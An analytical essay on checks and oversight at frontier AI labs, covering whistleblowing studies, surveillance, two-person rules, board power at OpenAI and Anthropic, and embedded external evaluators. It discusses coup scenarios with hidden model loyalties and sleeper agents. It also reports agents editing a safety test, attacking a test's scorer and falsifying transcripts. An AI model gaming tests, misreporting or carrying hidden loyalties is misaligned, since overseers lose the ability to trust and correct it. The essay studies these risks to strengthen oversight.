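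This is strong evidence that a high number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a company is badly run, but much weaker evidence that reporting prevents lawsuits. Internal Auditor quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with weaker governance and internal controls are less likely to use their systems actively. Those companies may well be sued more often for reasons unrelated to the hotline.

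An invented example shows how this could produce the same pattern. There are 100 well-run companies with nine lawsuits each, and 100 badly run ones with eleven each. Hotlines make no difference to the number of lawsuits, but 70 of the well-run companies have busy hotlines, compared with 30 of the badly run ones.

| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Average lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hotline | 70 | 30 | 9.6 |
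| Quiet hotline | 30 | 70 | 10.4 |

Companies with busy hotlines have about 8% fewer lawsuits, but this could be true even if the hotlines prevented none. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences such as size and profit, but good management, which could explain both the busy hotlines and the fewer lawsuits, is difficult to measure. The true effect could still be large. Hotlines probably prevent some lawsuits, because a manager who learns of harassment early can stop it before it leads to one.

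Stubben and Welch also found less active use of internal reporting systems at rapidly growing companies, which is a concern for AI labs because few companies have ever grown faster. Lawsuits would be a poor measure of a lab's success, though, because they count harm to people who know about it and can sue, while internal oversight is partly meant to catch a dangerous model before it harms anyone.

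In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied every reported fraud case in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had revealed the fraud. According to a 2007 version of the paper, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. People with an explicit mandate to find fraud revealed only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened financial oversight, and slightly more than half afterwards.

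The study supports having several independent ways to discover a problem, since no single group found a fifth of the cases. The 19% figure doesn't measure how likely an employee who sees fraud is to report it. The sample contains only frauds that somebody revealed, so the figure could be the same even if nearly every witness stayed silent.

Employees probably matter more at an AI lab than they did in these cases, because so few outsiders can examine unreleased models. The improvement after Sarbanes-Oxley is a mildly encouraging sign that giving auditors and regulators stronger duties can help, although a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

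Dyck and colleagues also found that access to information and financial rewards made people more likely to come forward, while concern for reputation generally did little. Rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Rewards would be harder to design for AI safety. When the government recovers stolen money, it can give the whistleblower a share, but stopping a dangerous launch recovers no money. Someone would have to fund the reward and decide how much a warning was worth when the disaster never happened.

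### Surveillance at work

Labs also rely on logs and monitors, and psychologists have studied how workers respond to electronic monitoring. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Monitoring was associated with greater stress, whatever form it took.

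Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples and found similarly that monitored employees were slightly more stressed and performed no better overall. This agreement is reassuring, but the two findings aren't completely independent, because meta-analyses of the same subject usually share many studies.

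These results are a good reason not to expect logging everything to make researchers more productive. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would catch a thief, because performance here means how well people do their ordinary work. A monitor that prevented one theft of model weights in ten years could be worth having even if it made nobody work faster. An average across many jobs also can't show how AI researchers would react, since they can easily find work elsewhere and many already accept logging of their code changes.

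The finding about purpose is the most useful for a lab. Staff who know a log exists to detect copied weights and altered tests will probably accept it more readily than staff who suspect managers use it to count their working hours. A lab should write down what its central record is for and forbid other uses, including performance reviews. The lab can also tell staff what information it collects, who can read that information and how long it is kept, without revealing what triggers an alert.

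### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and the anthrax letters

People who work with nuclear weapons accept much stricter checks. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. Personnel reliability programmes screen people for this work through background, medical and psychological checks, and require supervisors and colleagues to report worrying changes in someone's behaviour.

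A reliability programme has to predict who might become dangerous, which is very difficult when dangerous people are rare. Suppose 5,000 people have access to a dangerous material and five of them would misuse it. A screening test that identifies 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 2% of the others would identify four of the five and flag about 100 innocent people. A real test of character would probably do worse. The two-person rule doesn't require this prediction because it applies to everyone, but it fails if the two people conspire or one of them stops paying attention.

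Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. According to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

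If the FBI was right, the danger came from a trusted expert whose job required access. By 2008, Fort Detrick had a reliability programme meant to identify workers with mental health problems. 6abc reports that the programme relied on Ivins to disclose his own. Kathleen Carr, a former colleague who had helped set it up, never saw signs of mental illness in him and said that "he seemed his usual collegial self". The programme began after the letters were sent, so it couldn't have prevented them, but it is discouraging that someone who knew both Ivins and the warning signs noticed nothing.

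The case against Ivins may also be weaker than it looked. PBS describes two security reviews that found dozens of former employees on Fort Detrick's personnel lists, new staff working with deadly germs before their background checks were complete, and poor control of the anthrax stocks. Other people may therefore have had easier access to the anthrax than investigators assumed.

Whichever account is correct, labs should keep access lists current and should not let checks on sensitive actions depend on anyone's impression of a colleague's character. After the FBI named Ivins, some people proposed making scientists work in pairs, holding unannounced inspections and installing video cameras, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. All three measures would apply regardless of how a scientist seemed to colleagues.

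If someone steals a warhead, the next inventory count will show that it is missing. Counting works less well for a pathogen such as anthrax, because a scientist can take a tiny sample and grow more, leaving the stock apparently complete. Model weights are more like the pathogen, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Counting is therefore little use to an AI lab, which has to detect or prevent the copying itself. This is a strong argument for rules like Anthropic's two-person approval for access to weights.

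The rule works less well for ordinary AI research. A second person can see a colleague open the wrong freezer, but may miss three harmful lines in a 2,000-line code change that an agent wrote overnight. People also couldn't watch every agent as it works. The second person then approves changes out of habit, with little checking.

Strict rules can also drive away the people a field needs. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2009), warned that an overly burdensome reliability programme could be "a powerful disincentive" to responsible research, while weak security would leave the country vulnerable. Psychological screening at an AI lab could similarly discourage staff if they believed that anxious or argumentative colleagues would lose access. People who worry about safety may look anxious and argue with their managers, and a reliability programme could give those managers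 a pretext for removing them.

American rules covered more than 80 pathogens and toxins, and the National Research Council committee wanted the government to rank them by their potential as weapons and concentrate its resources on the most dangerous, according to Science Codex's *Securing biological select agents and toxins will require developing a culture*. An AI lab could do the same by reserving two-person checks for a short list of actions, such as copying weights, switching off a monitor or changing a safety test. Biologists had decades of experience with anthrax to guide their ranking, but AI labs have to revise theirs whenever a new model can do something the last one couldn't.

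## Who checks the people in charge?

Executives normally decide which actions at an AI lab need two people's approval. They also decide who may read the activity record, and they can dismiss the people who run the monitors. A chief executive who wanted a private copy of a model's weights could start by removing the requirement that two people approve copying them.

Monitoring only junior staff gives their leaders more power. If an engineer and the chief executive both know that a model failed a safety test, the chief executive could search a complete record of staff activity to see whom the engineer has told, but the engineer could not check whether the chief executive has told the board.

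This is a problem even when nobody is plotting anything. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring thought their leaders were putting speed first, and those leaders had the final say.

### How AI could free leaders from their staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if leaders no longer needed their staff. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and engineers can refuse to write code or can tell someone what they were asked to write. AI that outperforms top human experts could remove this check, and at the extreme a small group could use it to take over a country.

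Part of the danger is that very few people may have access to the strongest models. As models become more dangerous, labs will let fewer people use them, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risk. Automation would reduce the number of users further, because researchers replaced by AI would no longer need the strongest models. Eventually, one person might direct a vast AI workforce without anyone else knowing how capable it was.

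An AI workforce might also be openly loyal to a lab's leaders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The lab then has a workforce that will carry out orders a human engineer might have refused.

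A leader could order obedient AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. The new models would appear to serve the public or the company, pass their safety tests, and build the same loyalty into their successors. If a government later used them to run its weapons, it could unknowingly give the leader control of those weapons. A lab's exclusive access to its strongest AI makes hidden loyalties harder to detect, because outside auditors would have to work with weaker systems.

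Replacing staff with AI matters because every person involved in a scheme might expose it. Suppose that tampering with a model takes 20 people, each with a 10% chance of refusing and telling someone. The chance that all 20 go along with it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI does the work of 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. The AI only needs to do ordinary engineering without objecting, which takes no great political skill.

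### Objections to the argument

Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Some of the early steps now look quite realistic, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. The later steps are much more speculative, because a coup would need a lot of strategic judgement, which was a weak point of the agents METR assessed in early 2026.

Hidden loyalties would also be difficult to build. The leader would need a model that deceives everyone else, serves the leader reliably and passes both behaviors on to its successors. Labs in 2026 could not even stop their agents from cheating on tests. Forethought points to experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, but it says the deception developers can train into today's systems is basic and easy to discover. Better AI should help both auditors and plotters,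 and it is unclear which side will gain more.

Competition is another obstacle. If several companies have similar models, no single leader has exclusive access to the best capabilities, and a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Forethought agrees the danger would be much greater with only one leading project. But it expects the number of projects to fall as training becomes more expensive, and thinks a company whose AI speeds up its research could pull far ahead. Executives at one of several competing companies could still abuse their position, though a coup would be harder.

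The hardest objection to answer is that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous could remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes that many could be removed, but replies that some are hard for one person to remove, such as terms in a contract between a lab and a government, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects that many would-be abusers would act only if an easy chance came up.

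That last reply is the most persuasive, and because it also applies to much smaller abuses, the case for checking leaders doesn't depend on a coup being likely. An executive who would never plan to hide a failed test might still hide one the night before a launch if it took one click, but probably not if two colleagues had to sign off.

### What Forethought would change

Forethought wants labs to share information about what their models can do, who uses them, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. The recipients would include a significant number of employees, independent auditors, government officials, and legislators from all major parties, and the public would get redacted versions.

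Computing power is especially useful to track because a chief executive can keep a project out of meetings but cannot train a model without a great many chips. If the projects that staff know about account for only 94% of the computing power in use, an auditor should ask what the other 6% is being used for.

Forethought also recommends audits for hidden loyalties. Auditors would examine the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full change history. Independent outsiders should do this if possible. If a company won't give them full access, its own team could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one, but this is a weak substitute when the suspect employs the internal team.

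Forethought suggests distributing authority through strong independent boards and through contracts that let governments and companies veto each other's most dangerous projects. Different human teams would also control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all the work. This division of work would be deliberately inefficient, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to drop it.

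The strongest models should also be available to several parties. For example, employees and auditors would both have access to AI that is good at AI research, so that nobody else could use it to build loyalties that employees and auditors can't detect. This conflicts with need-to-know rules, and Forethought accepts that wide access to military capabilities would be dangerous. But most of the benefit comes from giving access to a handful of people instead of one. A person working alone will not report their own misconduct. With the rates assumed earlier for leaks and reports, adding four colleagues raises the chance of a report from zero to about 11%, while the yearly chance of a leak rises from 0.2% to only 1%.

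### Approvals and logs that bind executives too

Multi-party authorisation restrains executives only if they can't choose who approves their requests. Suppose a lab requires two approvals from a pool of ten people, only three of whom would approve an improper request from the chief executive. Such a request would always succeed if the chief executive picked the two approvers, but would have a 1 in 15 chance if software picked them at random.

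If the executive can resubmit a refused request to a new random pair of approvers each time, it has about a 50% chance of getting through within ten attempts. Each approver therefore needs to see earlier refusals, and at least one should work outside the executive's chain of command. A lab should also make stopping easier than starting, so that one person can pause a training run but two must agree to resume it. A second, independent approver might have delayed OpenAI's July 7 restart of its cyber tests.

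Forethought would apply similar rules to models without safety restrictions, which would be very useful to a rogue executive. Anyone who wanted to use one would need permission from several people or have to use an interface that logs everything. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can strip out a model's restrictions, is harder to control. Researchers routinely do it for good reasons, so a lab can't treat every case as an emergency.

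Logs need protection from being switched off as well as edited. One option is for the logging system to send a short signed message every hour to someone the chief executive does not manage, such as an auditor who works for the board. If the messages stop, the auditor asks why. An executive could still invent a technical fault, but would have to do so within hours, and to someone whose job is to question the explanation. Without such an alarm, a gap can last for months. Anthropic, for example, failed to log flagged biological content for 11 months.

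Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends, and keeping copies in several safe places. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't protect against tampering during training, because the fingerprint would then be taken from the compromised model.

### Internal audit and the direct line to directors

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs should set up internal audit teams, as companies in other industries do. An internal audit team checks whether the company's ways of managing risk work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

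Schuett places this team in the "three lines" model, which most listed companies use in some form. The first line, such as a training team, does the work and is responsible for its risks. The second line, such as a safety team, supports and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in either job and tells the board how well both are going.

In the case of the edited safety test, the training team should have kept its agent from changing the test, and the safety team should have noticed that the hard cases were missing. An internal auditor would ask why an agent had permission to edit a test, how many other tests it could have edited, and whether anyone checks that a passing result is real. The auditor would report the answers to the directors, and the head of research could not rewrite that report.

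This differs from giving the head of safety a direct line to the board, though a lab should have both. A chief risk officer might tell directors that the chance of a serious incident is low. The head of internal audit would tell them whether the method behind that estimate is sound. Neither line is much use if the chief executive can fire the person using it, so the board should have to approve firing either of them. The board should also meet them regularly without the chief executive, because if it meets them only when something is wrong, everyone will know that somebody has complained.

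Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results, because researchers who want to release a model may play down worrying results. Auditors could also check whether the company actually follows its own safety policy. Such policies commit companies to pausing if safeguards are inadequate, and because a pause is extremely expensive, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are fine. Whistleblowers could also report to auditors, whom they may trust more than a department that answers to management.

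Studies cited by Schuett associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with company hotlines, this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also acknowledges that auditors slow work down and that senior managers can capture them. Auditors may also lack the skill to spot the problem. This could be a serious limit at an AI lab, because few people understand both auditing and frontier training, and the labs' research teams can pay them more. A board can also receive so many reports from different reviewers that it stops reading them carefully, so a lab that adds an audit team should drop or merge some other reports.

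When Schuett examined public information about the leading labs, none seemed to have an internal audit team of this kind. They may have had one without publicising it, and some may have created one since.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board controlled the company through a non-profit and had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. It also had information from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, drawing largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

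On November 17, the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

This case succeeded at all four steps from seeing a problem to acting on it. Senior staff saw something they thought was wrong and reported it, and people with authority heard them and acted. But the action lasted less than a week. Legal documents gave the directors their power, but the company could not do without the staff and investors who backed Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them.

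One lesson is that good information is of little use if the people who receive it can't make their decisions last. The outcome probably also taught OpenAI's staff that complaining to the board may not work, since the complainants' side lost and the person they had complained about came back.

The competing interpretation is that the board had enough authority but used it badly. An independent review found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors acted on a short timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They also gave employees very little explanation, so staff had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation against him.

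In a paper that Fortune (2026) describes, Fried argues that mission "guardians" harmed investors and also undermined the mission they were meant to protect. Fried concludes that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". This is plausible for OpenAI if the crisis left Altman with a friendlier board and discouraged other companies from trying strong oversight. It is hard to prove, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the directors had stayed silent.

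Both readings are probably partly right. The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever testified that he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. But secrecy also kept them from preparing staff and investors for the decision. A year of regular audit reports might have helped, because the directors could have cited them without exposing the people who had confided in them. Schuett is more cautious and says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. Many details of the case were not public, and Schuett also warns against relying too much on reports that Altman withheld information or lied.

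Boards also need powers they can use without starting a crisis. If dismissing the chief executive is the only serious step directors are prepared to take, they will tolerate a lot before taking it. Delaying one release by three weeks or ordering an outside inquiry is much less likely to set off a revolt, and is easy to reverse if the directors turn out to be wrong.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders?

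Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the senior person in charge of its main safety policy. Under the 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer can see a great deal. In late 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary manager, but less independent of the other founders.

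The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It can therefore replace a director who ignores safety without first persuading investors.

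The Trust could stop a project mainly by choosing directors who are willing to stop it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a version of a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the Trust can also stop company decisions. Besides its regular briefings, the Trust receives advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Much of this information presumably comes from the executives the Trust is meant to check. An internal auditor who also reported to the trustees would give them a second source.

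Anthropic's seven founders have a joint company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings, and would need two more founders to form a majority.

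In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. Founder control protects the company from the kind of investor pressure that helped defeat OpenAI's board, but not from the founders themselves.

The Trust formally chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders choose three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes an exception for one of the Trust's seats. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. The Trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders, and employees could decide who holds the seventh.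 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

An employee vote mainly limits the Trust, because it takes place when the committee disagrees with the Trust. It could also check management if the ballot is secret and voters can see the relevant test results, since staff know better than any trustee how the company behaves. But in November 2023, OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported the chief executive, partly because their jobs and shares depended on the company's survival. Anthropic's employees could have the same reasons to support theirs.

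A vacant board seat can matter even more than the formal rules. On October 7, 2026, before the share sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors chosen by the Trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty Trust seat. The chief executive could break a tie, and so would have decided whether to stop a training run if the board had split evenly over it. The seat was still empty later that month. The Trust should fill such seats quickly, and a tie over a safety decision would be better settled by pausing the work.

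### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company staff who review safety evidence. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders decide. The group can slow a launch by persuading the chief executive, but it can't stop one that the chief executive insists on.

The Safety and Security Committee has substantial formal power. According to Fortune, it can veto safety-related decisions and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints all of the company's directors. Compliance staff can forward employees' concerns to the committee, and California's SB 53 separately requires quarterly reports to directors. Vetoing one decision is also much easier than firing the chief executive.

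Fried doubts that this board is any more constrained than the 2023 board, arguing that Altman selected the current directors and that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would therefore largely be checking its own directors' decisions. Fried does expect the directors to avoid doing "anything crazy" in the near term. OpenAI could answer part of this criticism by publishing how often the committee has used its veto or delayed a decision, even without naming the models.

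Outsiders have less information about oversight at Google DeepMind. Schuett described its Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. The company's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also gives an AGI Safety Council a review role. Both councils are internal, and final authority rests with the leaders of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The councils may be very good at catching a research team's mistakes, but they are poorly placed to overrule the executives above them.

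| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it stop work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Jointly with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Yes, by majority vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Mainly by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company | No, it advises |
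| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, by veto |
| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | They review, but Alphabet's leaders have the final say |

A board could test whether the company will obey it before an emergency arises. Once a year, the directors could order a one-day halt to a training run without warning and have an auditor confirm from the computing records that the chips stopped. The company would lose a day's work. If the halt took a week of argument, the directors would learn that they could not count on being obeyed in an emergency.

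## Can outsiders working inside the company do the checking?

A director who wants to know whether a model passed its safety tests can ask the executives, who may be keen to launch it, or the staff, who may worry about their jobs. It would help to have an embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By the end of November, Anthropic had let some in and OpenAI had signed its first agreements.

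### What inside access adds

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst harm may happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Much of the risk also depends on how the company oversees a model, including whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alert. Finally, a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

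The Hugging Face attack supports the first two points, because it happened during a test of unreleased models and staff had already seen warning signs. Someone who tested the finished model later would have been too late to prevent the attack and would have learned nothing about the decision to keep testing. The argument is a good one, although Apollo Research does this kind of work and so benefits if labs accept it.

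An embedded evaluator might read internal documents and chat messages, interview staff, search training data and test a model partway through its training. In the edited safety test case, an outsider with only the finished model might find that it fails the hard cases. An embedded evaluator could also find the agent's edit in the change log, read the ticket that called the test flaky, and ask the team lead who wrote it. The lab needs all this information to prevent a repeat.

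Apollo Research points out that outsiders can also study sensitive material that a lab won't publish and report only their conclusions, and can share rare expertise across several companies. It concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could.

### Testing the company's claims

Even evaluators who can look at anything need to decide what to examine first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

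The claims it has in mind concern scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it during internal use.
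4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An outsider with a copy of the finished model could test the second claim reasonably well. Testing the first requires access to the training data and rewards, and testing the third requires records of what the model did inside the company.

The third claim is almost impossible to prove because it contains the word "never". Suppose a model has handled 10 million internal sessions and evaluators find no attempts in a random sample of 30,000. By the rule of thumb used earlier for training data, the full set could contain up to about 1,000 attempts. A single clear attempt would disprove the claim. Evaluators will therefore learn more by searching where attempts are most likely than by sampling at random, though they then can't use the result to estimate how common attempts are.

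This approach makes it harder for a company to respond to criticism by saying it meant something else. But evaluators may miss whatever the claims leave out, and none of the four covers an employee stealing weights or an on-call engineer letting a dangerous test continue. A lab could add claims about its people, for example that staff investigated every severe alert within an hour, and evaluators could check those against the logs.

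### From pledges to agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to pledge "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods. Amodei called this access the key step in verifying any agreement to slow AI development, and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

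On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, on what would make checks by outside evaluators working inside labs credible. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks labs to use several evaluating organisations, give them the access that senior staff have for comparable work, and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits. Under its terms, evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab and should be able to speak to its board promptly, without anyone filtering what they say. These terms seem reasonable, although some signatories work for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from them.

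Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, a place to work, and almost as much freedom to use internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators and says the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

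OpenAI followed on November 16 with four agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The fourth partner is the research organisation Transluce.

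The table compares two of these arrangements with two earlier investigations.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13 | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR's autumn study of Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
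| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developers | Confidential material, and most of what staff say |

METR is funded by donations and took no payment from either company for the two earlier investigations, though labs also give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people outside the company should probably not count it as independent checking.

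### Is scoped access enough?

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as an apparent retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

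OpenAI says access should depend on what each evaluation needs. It also writes that the most useful reports specify which claim an evaluation was meant to test. A team testing one claim rarely needs all of the company's files, and narrow access also limits what a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what an assessor will need to examine. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, but if it found agents there using a trick they had learned in a smaller run six weeks earlier, it would need OpenAI's agreement to look at the smaller run. Likewise, in the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's investigation of the attack, or its plans to fix the problem.

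A lab could keep access narrow at first and let evaluators ask to extend it whenever they find a lead. If the lab had to answer within, say, two working days, and the evaluators could publish any refusal, it would have a good reason to agree. Mowshowitz is right that this is still less access than an employee gets. But labs restrict their own employees too, so "employee-level" access could be very limited if it matched an ordinary engineer's. The AI Evaluator Forum's comparison with senior staff who assess risks is much more useful.

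### What evaluators have found so far

Outsiders can catch some errors just by reading documents carefully. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but said the evidence in the report did not establish this. For example, the survey of staff was too small and too vague, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

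The Hugging Face investigators had much more to work with, because OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which matters to anyone who relies on those records, including OpenAI's own staff.

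Six days was very little time to examine an attack this complicated. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and reading them at one minute each would take about 146 working days. The three outsiders had at most 18 working days between them on the premises. They could cover the material only by having AI sort it, and OpenAI helped by letting them run models at unusually high rates. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and it does show that a company in a crisis can let outsiders in quickly.

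In a longer study that autumn, METR instead tried to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

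The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

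This is decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weak evidence of how much. It also shows little about what full employee-like access can achieve, because about nine of the 11 weeks had passed before Anthropic announced that access, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models during the study.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in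 the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

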